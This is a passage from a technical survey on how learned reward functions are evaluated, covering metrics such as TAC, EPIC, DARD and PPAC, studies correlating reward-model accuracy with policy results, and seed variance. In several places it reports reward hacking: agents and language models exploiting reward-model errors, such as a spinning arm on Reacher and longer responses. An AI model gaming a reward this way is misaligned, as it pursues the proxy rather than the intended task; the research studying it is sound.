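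Some researchers now report TAC instead of training policies. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) does so partly because training would take too many resources. It also argues that TAC is a strong measure on a large and diverse set of trajectories because it covers the whole ranking, while policy training tests only the highest-ranked behaviours. However, those are the behaviours an agent will seek out, as happened with the spinning arm on Reacher.

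The source of the trajectories also affects comparisons between methods. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) scored five methods on trajectories that agents produced during training. Its own method had the highest TAC on a walking task (0.72) and a standing task (0.63), but scored 0.60 on a running task, where PEBBLE scored 0.88. If each method was scored on its own agent's trajectories, the test sets may have differed in difficulty.

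### Distance from the true reward

When the true reward is available, researchers can compare it with the learned reward at each step instead of comparing rankings. But a rescaled or shaped copy of the true reward is just as good, even though its values differ. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) addressed this in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* with a measure called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison).

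EPIC first removes any shaping. Let m(s) be the average reward for a step that starts in state s, takes a random action and ends in a random state, and let M be the average of m(s) over all starting states. The adjusted reward for a step from s to s′ with action a is

C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γm(s′) − m(s) − γM.

Suppose a task has two equally likely states, low and high, with potentials of 0 and 10. The reward consists only of shaping, and γ is 0.9. A step from low to high earns 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9. The averages are m(low) = 4.5, m(high) = −5.5 and M = −0.5, so the adjustment removes the shaping and leaves a reward of 9 − 4.95 − 4.5 + 0.45 = 0.

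EPIC then removes scale by taking the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over a chosen distribution of steps:

distance = √((1 − ρ) / 2).

The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards, 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for exact opposites. Unlike TAC, it depends on the size of the differences in reward. In the driving example, a reward of −50 for a crash instead of −200 reverses the choice between driving and staying parked, but the distance is only about 0.06. This assumes that each of the three outcomes is a single step, all three count equally and neither reward contains shaping.

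Gleave and colleagues prove that EPIC limits regret:

regret ≤ 16K‖R‖ × distance / (1 − γ).

‖R‖ measures the size of the true reward. K is the largest ratio of how often an optimal policy for either reward visits a step to how often that step appears in the chosen distribution, so it is at least 1. The bound implies that regret approaches 0 as the distance does, but it is too loose to certify most learned rewards. If γ is 0.99 and every true reward is 1 or −1, regret cannot exceed 200 for any learned reward. Even when K is 1, the bound is below 200 only for distances under 0.125.

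Gleave and colleagues tested the measure in PointMaze, where an agent steers a point around a wall to a goal. They designed one reward, Mirage, to make the measure fail. Mirage matches the true reward everywhere except near a false goal on the far side of the wall, where it gives a higher reward than at the true goal. The table shows each reward's EPIC distance from the true reward, computed on steps from three sources, and the true return of policies trained on that reward.

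| Reward | Random actions | Expert policy | Mixture of both | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | −5.2 |
| Learned from per-step scores | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.5 |
| Learned from preferences | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 |
| Learned by adversarial imitation | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.000 | 0.397 | −30.4 |

EPIC correctly predicted which of the three learned rewards would produce good policies, whatever the source of the steps. Mirage produced the worst policy, but its EPIC distance from the true reward was smaller than any learned reward's when the steps came from random actions or from the expert alone. The expert and the random agent both rarely go near the false goal. A mixture of the two gets around the wall and then wanders, so it reaches the false goal often enough for EPIC to detect the error.

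Gleave and colleagues also tried correlating the returns of whole episodes, which is closer to what TAC does. That measure was less stable. The preference-learned reward had a distance of 0.025 when the episodes came from random actions and 0.360 when they came from the expert. On another task, the distance between two equivalent rewards was 0.56 because the episodes began in different states.

### Impossible steps

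EPIC's adjustment pairs each state with random next states, many of which could not follow it. A reward function learned for a robot arm, for example, was never trained on the arm jumping across its workspace in a single step, so its output for such a step is close to arbitrary. In *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022) replaced the random next states with ones that a model of the environment predicts, and called the result the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD).

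On Reacher, Wulfe and colleagues compared a reward learned from preferences with one learned from per-step scores. Policies trained on the preference reward earned 32.8, while those trained on the score-based reward earned 82.3. On steps from random actions, EPIC wrongly ranked the preference reward as closer to the true reward (a distance of 0.165, against 0.182). DARD ranked the two correctly (0.064 for the preference reward, against 0.050), but the gap was small for such a large difference in performance.

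DARD works poorly when all the steps available from a state have nearly the same reward, because noise in the learned reward can then outweigh the real differences. Wulfe and colleagues point out that this happens in robot tasks with short time steps and a smooth reward, such as the negative distance to a goal. Many continuous-control tasks have both of these features.

*STARC* (2023) describes a family of such measures, each with three parts: a way to remove shaping, a way to remove scale, and a way to measure the remaining difference. According to the survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), STARC distances give both lower and upper bounds on the difference in performance. A large distance therefore guarantees that the reward can lead to some loss. EPIC has no lower bound. Gleave and colleagues explain that no reward distance can have one in every environment, since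 regret is always zero where actions have no effect.

All of these measures treat the benchmark's reward as the truth, but it can be flawed too. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) tested systems in which a language model writes reward functions and revises them based on how the resulting policies behave. On simulated humanoid robots, nine of the 67 learned policies earned more than 75% of the benchmark reward for walking or crawling, and human raters judged all nine unnatural.

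### The choice of distribution can reverse the verdict

Tien and colleagues compared reward models that differed in one respect at a time. They computed each model's EPIC distance from the true reward, both on the data used for reward learning and on the behaviour seen during policy training.

| Reward model | Distance on reward-learning data | Distance on policy data |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy labels | 0.136 | 0.164 |
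| Error-free labels | 0.165 | 0.130 |
| Larger network | 0.210 | 0.707 |
| Smaller network | 0.233 | 0.598 |
| Some relevant inputs hidden | 0.684 | 0.699 |
| All relevant inputs visible | 0.165 | 0.309 |

The model trained on noisy labels was closer to the true reward on the data it learned from, but farther from it on policy data. The comparison between network sizes showed the same reversal. In both cases, a researcher who measured EPIC only on the reward-learning data would have chosen the wrong model, and relying on pairwise accuracy on similar data might have led to the same mistake.

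The reversal between the two networks is much stronger than the one between noisy and error-free labels. When the distances are converted back to correlations, noisy labels give 0.96 and error-free labels 0.95 on the reward-learning data, but 0.95 and 0.97 on policy data. These differences are small for averages over three seeds. The larger network's correlation with the true reward fell from 0.91 to about zero, while the smaller network's fell from 0.89 to 0.28.

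Hiding relevant inputs did not cause a reversal. The reward-learning data were enough to identify the bad model, probably because the missing information affects ordinary as well as unusual behaviour. A distance measured on existing data can therefore detect errors that occur throughout the data, but not errors that only an optimised policy reaches. Measuring the distance on policy data solves this problem but requires training the policy first, which these metrics are supposed to avoid.

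### A chain of improving policies

EPIC, DARD and STARC need the true reward. Wang and colleagues designed the Policy Preference Alignment Coefficient (PPAC), presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, to use only preference pairs. They assume that all the preferred trajectories come from an expert policy that is optimal under the unknown true reward, and that all the rejected ones come from a single worse policy. The two trajectories in a pair start in the same state.

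1. Estimate Q(s, a), the true return from taking action a in state s and then following the expert. The estimation alternates between raising Q for the expert's actions relative to those of a learning policy and shifting that policy towards actions with high Q.
2. Train a network to imitate the rejected trajectories. This clone is the first policy in the chain.
3. Improve the policy in rounds. Each round multiplies the probability of every action by exp(A/α) and rescales the results to sum to 1. A is the action's Q minus the average Q of the current policy's actions, and α controls the size of the change.
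4. Select K policies from the chain, spaced about evenly by estimated value.
5. Run each selected policy several times from the start state of each pair. Rank the policies by their average return under the candidate reward.
6. Calculate the Spearman correlation between this ranking and the order of the chain, then average it over the start states.

For the third step, suppose there are two actions with Q values of 1 and 0, α is 1, and the first policy picks the better action 20% of the time. The next three policies then pick it 40%, 65% and 83% of the time. Wang and colleagues prove that if Q is exact, each round raises the true value of every state until the policy matches the expert, so the order of the policies in the chain is known without labels or a true reward.

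The Spearman correlation in the last step is

1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (K(K² − 1)),

where d is the difference between a policy's positions in the two rankings. With five policies, swapping two neighbours gives 0.9, and swapping the best with the worst gives −0.6.

PPAC avoids training a policy on each candidate reward, but it still needs a simulator or a robot to run the chain. The same runs can be used for every candidate.

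### Scores for the five rewards

In HalfCheetah, Wang and colleagues used 50 expert trajectories, 50 worse ones and a chain of 20 policies. They also tested two variants of PPAC that produce the chain differently. One adds increasing noise to a clone of the expert, as in D-REX, and the other takes snapshots from adversarial imitation, as in APEC.

| Reward | TAC | PPAC, noise | PPAC, imitation | PPAC |
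|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 1.000 | 0.935 | 0.977 | 0.987 |
| Shaped | 1.000 | 0.935 | 0.977 | 0.987 |
| Small bonus | 1.000 | 0.835 | 0.977 | 0.755 |
| Large bonus | 1.000 | 0.606 | 0.955 | 0.520 |
| Random | −1.000 | −0.949 | −0.949 | −0.929 |

TAC gave a perfect score to four of the five rewards. PPAC and the variant with noise both gave the intended order, with wide gaps. The imitation variant did not distinguish the small bonus from the true reward and barely distinguished the large one. Wang and colleagues suggest that its snapshots were too similar in quality.

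The variants did the opposite on DoorKey, a grid task in which the agent must fetch a key and open a door. The imitation chain scored the true, shaped, small-bonus and large-bonus rewards at 0.94, 0.91, 0.83 and 0.62, which is nearly the intended pattern. The noise chain scored them at 0.83, 0.91, 0.91 and 0.81, so the true reward scored below a flawed one. The true reward's score is a useful check on a chain because it can fall below 1 only if some policies are out of order or there are too few runs to rank them reliably. PPAC itself scored the true reward at 0.98 and separated the others correctly on this task too.

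A version of STARC with access to the true reward did worse than expected. In HalfCheetah, it gave the shaped reward a distance of 0.67 from the true reward and the small bonus only 0.25. STARC ignores shaping in theory, so the problem is probably how the experiment approximated STARC.

### Why the older metric gave perfect scores

Wang and colleagues conclude that pairwise preferences contain too little information to separate good rewards from moderately good ones. Their experiment does not show this, because it tested the two metrics on different behaviours. The preferred HalfCheetah trajectories all came from an agent with a return of about 12,000, and the rejected ones from a half-trained version of the same agent, so every pair compared the same two policies, which differed widely in skill. A reward that gives any substantial weight to speed would rank all the pairs correctly, even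 if it also included a bonus for height.

PPAC instead ranked 20 policies of graded quality, which form 190 pairs, many of them close. When a ranking has no ties, a Spearman correlation below 1 means that at least one pair is out of order, so Kendall's tau is also below 1. The rewards with bonuses would therefore also have scored below 1 on TAC with the same 20 policies. The experiment shows the value of graded behaviours, which Muslimani and colleagues had already recommended for TAC, rather than a weakness of comparing behaviours in pairs. Calculating both metrics on the same chain would show whether the Spearman correlation adds anything.

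The scores for the random reward also suggest that the test had too little variety. If that reward were independent noise at every step, it would order about half the pairs correctly, and TAC would be close to 0. But a fixed random function can happen to favour one policy over the other in nearly every run, so with only two policies its score tends towards 1 or −1. PPAC's −0.929 is probably also due to chance, and a different random function might have scored well above 0.

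The intended order of the five rewards also doesn't measure how useful they are. A small bonus for height might hardly change the best policy, and then a drop from 0.987 to 0.755 would exaggerate the harm.

Many preference datasets do not meet the assumption of an optimal expert. In the walker's training loop, the preferred clips come from a policy that is still changing and not yet optimal, and a clip preferred in one comparison could be rejected in another. The estimated Q values therefore do not describe an expert, and the proof that the chain improves does not apply. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the estimates also become unreliable with few trajectories.

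They also note that a high PPAC validates a reward only for behavior that the supplied trajectories cover. The policies in the chain range from the half-trained agent to the expert, and none of them has been optimized against the candidate reward, which could expose its errors. Mirage would probably score close to 1 on PPAC if no policy in the chain went near the false goal, although an agent trained on Mirage would go straight to that goal.

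## Correlation studies across many language reward models

Most control experiments compare only a few reward models, so they can show that an accurate model sometimes produces a bad policy, but not how closely accuracy and policy performance usually correlate. Language model researchers have compared up to 113 reward models in a single study. The correlations they report range from 0.87 to below zero, and much of that spread seems to come from differences in the models, the test prompts and the training method.

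### Prompts and responses

A language model is a policy that writes text. The prompt replaces the task and its starting state, and the response replaces the trajectory. The reward model usually gives the whole response a single score. A preference pair is two responses to the same prompt, and accuracy is defined as before. RewardBench (2024) was the first widely used benchmark for measuring this accuracy, with 2,985 prompts and two responses to each.

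The studies use reward models in three ways. In best-of-n selection, the language model writes n responses to a prompt, and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. The language model does not change. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), the reward model ranks a fixed set of responses, and the language model trains on pairs taken from that ranking. In proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a policy-gradient method, the language model keeps writing new responses and learns from the scores the reward model gives them.

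Best-of-n selection and DPO use only the reward model's ranking of responses, which accuracy measures. PPO also uses the size of the differences between rewards, and it can lead the policy to responses that were very unlikely before PPO.

### Choosing among finished responses

The strongest correlation comes from best-of-n selection. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a harder benchmark with 1,865 prompts in six areas, including factual accuracy, mathematics and safety. In five of the areas, the reward model has to score one right response above three wrong ones, so guessing gives 25%. Malik and colleagues also had Tulu 3 8B SFT, a small open language model, write 16 responses to each prompt in seven other tests, and each of 113 reward models selected one response per prompt. The correlation between a reward model's benchmark score and the average test score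 of its selections was 0.87.

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, compared best-of-n selection with PPO. They made ten reward models by reversing a different share of the training labels for each. Every model then took a turn as the true reward, with the others as imperfect copies of it. The outcome was the share of the possible improvement that a copy achieved:

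share = (true reward after optimising the copy − true reward at the start) / (true reward after optimising the true reward − true reward at the start).

If optimizing a learned reward model raises the true reward from 2 to 5, and optimizing the true reward itself raises it from 2 to 6, the share of the gain is 3/4. The Spearman correlation between accuracy and this share was 0.75 for best-of-n selection and 0.61 for PPO. Wen and colleagues call the link weak because reward models with similar accuracy led to quite different results. Under PPO, the most accurate reward model produced the best policy at most about half the time.

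In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) had people judge language models tuned with different reward models. Their benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations, includes 16,038 pairs of responses from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between two anonymous language models. They chose nine popular reward models that did well on RewardBench. Each reward model ranked 16 responses by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to each of 8,000 prompts, and the researchers used DPO to train a new language model on each set of rankings. Chatbot Arena users then cast 12,190 votes on these models and a few untuned ones.

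Accuracy on the human pairs predicted the votes better than any other measure Frick and colleagues tried, with an overall correlation of 0.77. The correlation rose to 0.80 when they scored each reward model by its accuracy on the kinds of prompt where it was weakest, perhaps because training can exploit a weakness in any area. Scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with the votes.

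With only nine reward models, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation of 0.77 runs from about 0.2 to 0.95. Picking the measure with the highest correlation out of many also tends to overstate that correlation. The test pairs and the final votes came from users of the same website, so the correlation may be weaker for a team whose test labellers and eventual users have different tastes.

### Training on the scores

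The link was much weaker when Malik and colleagues used PPO. They trained Tulu 3 8B SFT with 17 of their reward models and averaged its scores over nine tests; before this training, the average was 54.1. Reward models with very low benchmark scores gave poor results, but those with scores from 49.8 to 68.5 all raised the average to about 60. They reported the best checkpoint of each run, which hides any later decline and may make the reward models look more alike than they were.

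Some of the highest-scoring reward models did much worse than this. They were trained from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, while the policy was a Tulu model. Both descend from the same base model, but different developers trained them further. Performance also fell when the reward model was trained on a different set of prompts from the one used for PPO. Malik and colleagues therefore advise applying a top reward model's training recipe to one's own language model, rather than using the top model itself.

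Using a different benchmark would not have solved the problem, because across these 17 reward models, scores on RewardBench 2 correlated at 0.89 to 0.97 with scores on the original RewardBench, the two parts of Preference Proxy Evaluations, and one other benchmark.

Two reward models with almost the same accuracy can have opposite effects on the language models trained with them. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared two reward models that write out their reasons before choosing a response. Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B had accuracies of 74.1% and 74.7% on one benchmark, 87.9% and 88.5% on another, and 65.2% and 65.1% on a third. The reward rose steadily in both training runs, but the language model trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

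Lai and colleagues attribute the collapse to correct choices made for the wrong reasons, such as preferring a kind reply because it has bullet points. On the first benchmark, RRM-32B's reasons did not match the reference explanation in 59.0% of its correct choices, compared with 40.0% for Qwen3-14B. Lai and colleagues therefore propose a stricter score that counts a choice only if its reason is also right. This score clearly separates the two models on that benchmark, with Qwen3-14B at 44.5% and RRM-32B at 30.6%. Google's Gemini 3 Pro wrote the reference explanations and judged the matches, so the score partly measures similarity to Gemini's reasoning.

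### Harmful, benign and beneficial errors

Shang and colleagues analyzed policy gradient and showed that some reward errors help training. They sort reward errors by their effect on how fast the true reward rises.

| Error | Condition | Usual effect |
|---|---|---|
| A poor response gets a very high reward | Its reward exceeds the best response's | Harmful: the policy may learn the poor response |
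| A poor response gets a middling reward | The policy writes it more often than the best response | Harmful: training may stall there |
| A response other than the best gets a wrong reward | The reward is still below the policy's average | Benign |
| Any response gets a wrong reward | The policy almost never writes it | Benign |
| A mediocre response gets a low reward | The policy writes it more often than the best response | Beneficial: training avoids a stall |

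The fourth row holds only for a limited time. In the bound that Shang and colleagues prove, the initial probability of the misjudged responses must be exponentially smaller the longer training runs. A robot's policy often starts from random behaviour and trains for a million steps, which is long enough for a behaviour that was almost impossible at the start to become its main one, as with the spinning arm on Reacher.

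Shang and colleagues' harm-aware accuracy applies the third row by ignoring an error if the worse response's reward is below the policy's average for that prompt. Suppose the better response gets a reward of −0.5 and the worse one gets −0.2. Plain accuracy counts this as an error. Harm-aware accuracy ignores it if the policy's average is 0, but counts it if the average is −0.3. The same reward model can therefore have different scores for different policies. Shang and colleagues also tried giving more weight to pairs of responses that the policy was likely to write, following the fourth row, but this did not help consistently.

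InternLM2-1.8B, one of the 13 reward models, had very different effects on different policies. Its accuracy on the training prompts was 0.828, the sixth highest. It produced the largest gain of any reward model when used to train the language model OLMo-2-1B. When it was used to train Llama-3.2-1B, the true reward fell by 1.9, while every other reward model raised it by 0.3 to 0.5. A GPT model rated the trained Llama's responses better than the untrained version's in less than 1% of comparisons.

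### The prompts in the test

Shang and colleagues measured accuracy on prompts from the policy's training set and again on RewardBench 2. ArmoRM labelled both tests and served as the true reward, so a change of labeller cannot explain the difference in correlation between them. Their figures for the 13 reward models give the following Spearman correlations between accuracy and the gain in true reward.

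| Language model | Accuracy, training prompts | Harm-aware accuracy, training prompts | Accuracy, RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.1 | 0.3 | −0.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | −0.1 | 0.4 | −0.4 |
| OLMo-2-1B | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.9 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

With 13 reward models, a correlation must exceed about 0.55 in magnitude before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, and only the −0.9 correlation does. Still, accuracy on RewardBench 2 was the worse predictor for all four language models. RM-Gemma-2B had the lowest RewardBench 2 score, 0.39, but its accuracy on the training prompts was 0.78, and it produced the second-largest gain for both Llama-3.2-3B and OLMo-2-1B. RewardBench 2 contains many hard questions, and a reward model that ranks responses to them poorly may still rank responses to ordinary requests well enough to train a small language model.

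Wen and colleagues also found that accuracy became steadily less predictive of PPO results as they replaced more of the test prompts with paraphrases. The effect was smaller for best-of-n selection. Using responses from the policy itself made less difference, raising the correlation slightly for PPO, from 0.61 to 0.65, and lowering it for best-of-n selection, from 0.75 to 0.64.

Accuracy may not predict downstream results even when the test prompts cover the same subject. Accuracy on mathematics prompts correlated at 0.61 with best-of-n results on mathematics, but only at 0.15 with PPO results. PPO trains one policy for all subjects at once, so the reward model's errors on other prompts can also affect the policy's performance on mathematics.

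### A correlation that depends on one model

Users with different tastes may rank the same two responses differently. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) collected 2,830 questions from different users, each with a list of what the user wanted from the answer. For each question, a language model wrote one response that met these wishes and one that avoided them. Human raters gave both kinds of response high marks for general quality. The best reward model accuracy in any of the three subject areas was 75.94%.

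Ma and colleagues then used six reward models for best-of-16 selection and PPO with a very small language model. Another language model judged how well the responses met the users' wishes. Accuracy had a Spearman correlation of 0.26 with the best-of-16 results and 0.37 with the PPO results. For two earlier personalised benchmarks, the correlations were 0.03 to 0.14.

Six models are too few to support Ma and colleagues' description of their benchmark as a faithful predictor. InternLM2-1.8B, the reward model that ruined Llama-3.2-1B, had the lowest accuracy of the six but the second-best results with both methods. Without it, the correlations would be 0.70 and 0.90. The paper's confidence intervals are narrow because they cover only the uncertainty in measuring each model's accuracy on about a thousand pairs per subject, not the uncertainty from having only six models.

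### Why the correlations differ

| Study | Reward models | Use of the reward model | Outcome | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malik and colleagues | 113 | Best-of-16 | Average of seven tests | 0.87 |
| Frick and colleagues | 9 | DPO | Human votes | 0.77 |
| Wen and colleagues | 10 | Best-of-n | Share of possible gain | 0.75 |
| Wen and colleagues | 10 | PPO | Share of possible gain | 0.61 |
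| Ma and colleagues | 6 | Best-of-16 | Fit to the user's wishes | 0.26 |
| Ma and colleagues | 6 | PPO | Fit to the user's wishes | 0.37 |
| Shang and colleagues | 13 | Policy gradient | Gain in simulated true reward | −0.2 to 0.3 |

These correlations depend heavily on how widely the reward models vary in accuracy. Suppose accuracy has a correlation of 0.87 with performance across a wide range of models. Among models whose accuracies vary only a quarter as much, the correlation falls to 0.40, even if the relationship and the scatter around it stay the same. Malik and colleagues used a very wide range in their best-of-16 test, while Frick and colleagues chose strong models that would be hard to tell apart. A high correlation across all models therefore shows that a benchmark can weed out bad ones, but it is little help in choosing among the top five.

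A narrow range can weaken a correlation but cannot by itself make the true relationship negative. Developers may have tuned their models to the original RewardBench, which would raise scores without improving the reward models. Malik and colleagues suggest this because scores on the old and new benchmarks agreed less for other developers' models than for the team's own.

The optimiser matters too. Best-of-16 selection stays close to the starting policy because it can only choose among responses that policy has written, whereas PPO has no such limit. Wen and colleagues and Ma and colleagues both ran PPO without the usual penalty for moving away from the starting policy, which gave it more room to exploit the reward model's errors. In the experiment by Ma and colleagues, two of the six PPO policies were worse than the untrained language model, while best-of-16 selection improved on that model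 with all six reward models.

The studies also differ in how closely their outcome measures resemble the accuracy test. Frick and colleagues used human votes for both. In the study by Malik and colleagues, both the accuracy benchmark and the outcome tests were mostly based on whether answers were right or wrong. If the accuracy test and the outcome measure reward different things, even a perfect score on the accuracy test may not lead to a good outcome.

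### Accuracy as a cause

A correlation across reward models does not show that making one more accurate would improve the policy trained with it, because accuracy and good results may both come from a larger or better base model. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a report on training reasoning models, compares reward models with 7 to 72 billion parameters trained with the same recipe. The largest led to the best chat results. With the smallest, the policy tended to raise its reward by writing longer responses, while response lengths stayed much more stable with the largest. Higher RewardBench scores did not necessarily bring better chat results, and resistance to this kind of exploitation mattered more.

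Wen and colleagues came closer to testing causation by reversing labels to lower accuracy. But wrong labels change the sizes of the learned rewards as well as their order, and the sizes affect PPO through reward variance. Random reversals also differ from the errors of a model that has learned a misleading cue. The experiment shows that cleaner labels generally help, but it does not isolate the effect of accuracy.

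### Lessons for control

The finding about prompts probably carries over to robots. The closest equivalent of a training prompt is a task and its starting state, so the test trajectories should come from the tasks, objects and starting positions that the policy will face. A general robot benchmark could mislead in the same way as RewardBench 2 if its scenes differ from those used in training.

The best-of-n results should also apply when a robot uses a reward model only to choose among a few complete plans or to filter recorded runs for imitation. Accuracy on such plans or runs directly measures how well the model does these tasks. It is less informative when a policy will optimise the reward step by step, because a model can rank whole runs correctly while rewarding the wrong moments within them.

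Accuracy on a fixed test set probably predicts how well a policy will perform less reliably in robot control than in language, although no study of comparable size has measured this. A language model begins reinforcement learning already able to write good responses, and most training recipes keep it near that starting point. Many robot policies start with random movements and go through a clumsy stage before they become skilled, so the reward model has to be right over a much wider range of behaviour.

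The advice about lineage has no clear equivalent for small reward networks that start from random weights. It may matter for robot reward models built on large vision-language models, especially if the policy starts from a related model. In simulation, control researchers can use the ground-truth reward to label every test pair and score every policy, which most language researchers cannot do. They could train dozens of reward models on one task and measure the correlation without relying on votes or another learned model to judge the results.

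## How results vary across random seeds and tasks

A difference between two reward models means little unless it is larger than the difference between two runs of the same method. Repeat runs of one evaluation can differ for several reasons:

- **Trajectories.** A second batch of runs from the same noisy expert visits different states. Retraining the expert changes its habits as well.
- **Pairs.** If the budget doesn't cover every pair, chance or a selection rule decides which pairs get a label.
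- **Labels.** A person or a noisy simulated teacher may answer the same question differently the next time.
- **Reward network.** Its starting weights and the order of its training examples affect what it learns.
- **Policy training.** The policy has its own starting weights, exploratory actions and starting positions.
- **Final test.** The trained policy's score comes from a limited number of trials.

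Pairwise accuracy depends on the first four, and policy performance on all six. A reported spread covers only the sources that changed between runs.

| What researchers repeat | What the spread covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Policy training, on one reward model | Policy training and final test | Trajectories, pairs, labels, reward network |
| Reward and policy training, on the same labelled pairs | Both networks and final test | Trajectories, pairs, labels |
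| Labelling and everything after it | Labels, both networks, final test | Trajectories, pairs |
| The whole procedure | All six sources | Choice of task |

Suppose a policy's success rate varies with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points because of the data, 6 because of the reward network and 8 because of policy training. Five policies trained on one reward model would give a standard error of 8/√5 = 3.6 points, which leaves out the variation from the data and the reward network. With those included, the standard error of the method's average is √(10² + 6² + 8²/5) = 12.2 points. Training 50 policies would reduce the first figure to 1.1 points, but the second only to 11.7.

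The spread across runs sometimes has two sources. *PAWS* (Taranovic, Celik and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that updates a robot's policy using scores for whole clips instead of single steps. Ten people each labelled 50 pairs for two simulated arm tasks, and each of ten runs used a different person's labels, so the spread reflects both the seed and the labeller, as the researchers point out. On the button-pressing task, one version of the method succeeded in 56.2% of trials, plus or minus 5.6 points, compared with 82% plus or minus 6 with a simulated labeller. The similar spreads hint that differences between people added little, but the success rates are too far apart for a close comparison. Several runs on each person's labels would separate the two sources. McKinney and colleagues used a similar nested design, training five new policies on each of ten reward models.

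### Crossing and pairing seeds

A crossed design runs every combination of two kinds of seed. A data seed fixes the trajectories, pairs and labels, and a training seed fixes the randomness in reward and policy training. With five data seeds and three training seeds, each method needs 15 runs. Differences among the three runs on one dataset come from training, and any further differences between datasets come from the data.

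In the example above, training contributes a standard deviation of √(6² + 8²) = 10 points, the same as the data. If training noise is independent from one dataset to the next, the standard error of a method's average over 15 runs depends on how the runs are divided:

| Datasets | Runs per dataset | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 10.3 |
| 5 | 3 | 5.2 |
| 15 | 1 | 3.7 |

Using a new dataset for every run gives the most precise average, and the data is easy to label with a simulated teacher. Reusing each dataset across several seeds makes more sense when people supply the labels, or when researchers want to know which source of randomness affects the results most.

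Pairing means giving every method the same seeds and analysing the difference within each seed. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) takes the first step, running five methods with the same five seeds and the same policy-learning algorithm. It trains a simulated car against traffic that a second network is trained to make difficult. That network learns from preference pairs that favour the traffic pattern expected to give the car a lower return.

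| Source of the training traffic | Car's return | Crash rate |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded traffic | 42.66 | 0.344 |
| Difficult traffic picked from a fixed generator | 44.35 | 0.314 |
| Generator trained on pairs labelled once, at the start | 43.14 | 0.378 |
| Generator trained on demonstrations and preferences | 45.47 | 0.291 |
| Generator trained on new pairs as the car improves | 48.58 | 0.255 |

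New pairs gave the best average, and pairs labelled only once led to more crashes than recorded traffic did. But this comparison gives only means, so a reader cannot tell whether new pairs did best on every seed. Even winning on five out of five seeds would be modest evidence, because if two methods were equally good, one of them would beat the other on all five seeds one time in 16.

Standard deviations for two of the methods appear elsewhere in the study, as averages over five test environments. They are 1.63 for the generator trained on new pairs and 2.90 for the fixed generator, and the two methods' returns differ by 4.2. If their results on the same seed are uncorrelated, the difference has a standard error of √((1.63² + 2.90²)/5) = 1.5 and a 95% margin of 4.1. If the correlation is 0.8, the margin falls to 2.3. The benefit of pairing results by seed therefore depends on this correlation,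 which can only be calculated from the results for individual seeds.

Sharing a training seed may help little, because two policies that start from identical weights soon take different actions under different rewards and then encounter different random events. Sharing the data probably helps more. Methods that generate behaviours cannot use the same training trajectories, but they can start from the same expert or demonstrations and use the same number of labels and the same test set.

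The driving study does not describe crossing its seeds. A crossed version could draw five sets of traffic scenes, use three training seeds on each, and give all five methods the same 15 combinations. That would take 75 runs instead of 25.

### Why 1,770 pairs are not 1,770 observations

Even with a single trained reward model, the accuracy figure depends on which trajectories happened to be in the test set. On Reacher, Tien and colleagues measured an accuracy of 0.966 on 1,770 pairs. If the pairs were independent, the standard error would be

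√(0.966 × 0.034 / 1,770) = 0.004.

But all 1,770 pairs come from 60 trajectories, and each trajectory appears in 59 of them. Sixty trajectories can form only 30 pairs that have no member in common. If the trajectories are independent, so are those 30 pairs, and accuracy on them alone would have a standard error of

√(0.966 × 0.034 / 30) = 0.033.

Using all the pairs is at least as precise as using 30 of them, so the upper limit is 0.033, almost eight times the figure for independent pairs.

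The true value lies somewhere between, depending on whether a few trajectories cause most of the errors. An accuracy of 0.966 means about 60 misordered pairs. Two badly misjudged trajectories could account for nearly all of them if the model misordered half of their pairs. To estimate the standard error, take each trajectory's share of correctly ranked pairs, then calculate

standard error ≈ 2 × (standard deviation of the shares) / √60.

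In this example, two trajectories have a share of 0.5 and the other 58 have about 0.98. The standard deviation of these shares is 0.087, and the standard error is 0.022, five times what it would be if the pairs were independent. Another sample of 60 trajectories might easily contain four trajectories with a share of 0.5, or none.

A single trajectory could account for a small difference in accuracy. For example, the Reacher models trained on 7,140 and 52,326 pairs had test accuracies of 0.962 and 0.966, a difference of only seven test pairs.

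The driving study gives some evidence of how large the extra variation can be. To check the estimator that labels its pairs, the study simulated 32 traffic patterns in each of 20 scenes at four stages of training. Each scene yields 496 pairs at each stage, for a total of up to 39,680 per seed, but only pairs with a large enough gap in return counted. The estimator's accuracy averaged 0.80, with a standard deviation of 0.03 across five seeds. If the pairs were independent, the standard deviation would be below 0.007 even with only a tenth of them counted. Some of the excess is real variation in accuracy, since each seed has its own car and traffic generator, but a standard error based on the number of pairs would leave that out too.

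Resampling trajectories gives an interval that allows for the overlap:

1. Draw 60 trajectories at random from the 60 in the test set, putting each back after drawing it. Some will appear more than once and others not at all.
2. Form all pairs among them, leaving out any that match a trajectory with its own copy.
3. Calculate the accuracy.
4. Repeat this a few thousand times and report the range of the middle 95% of results.

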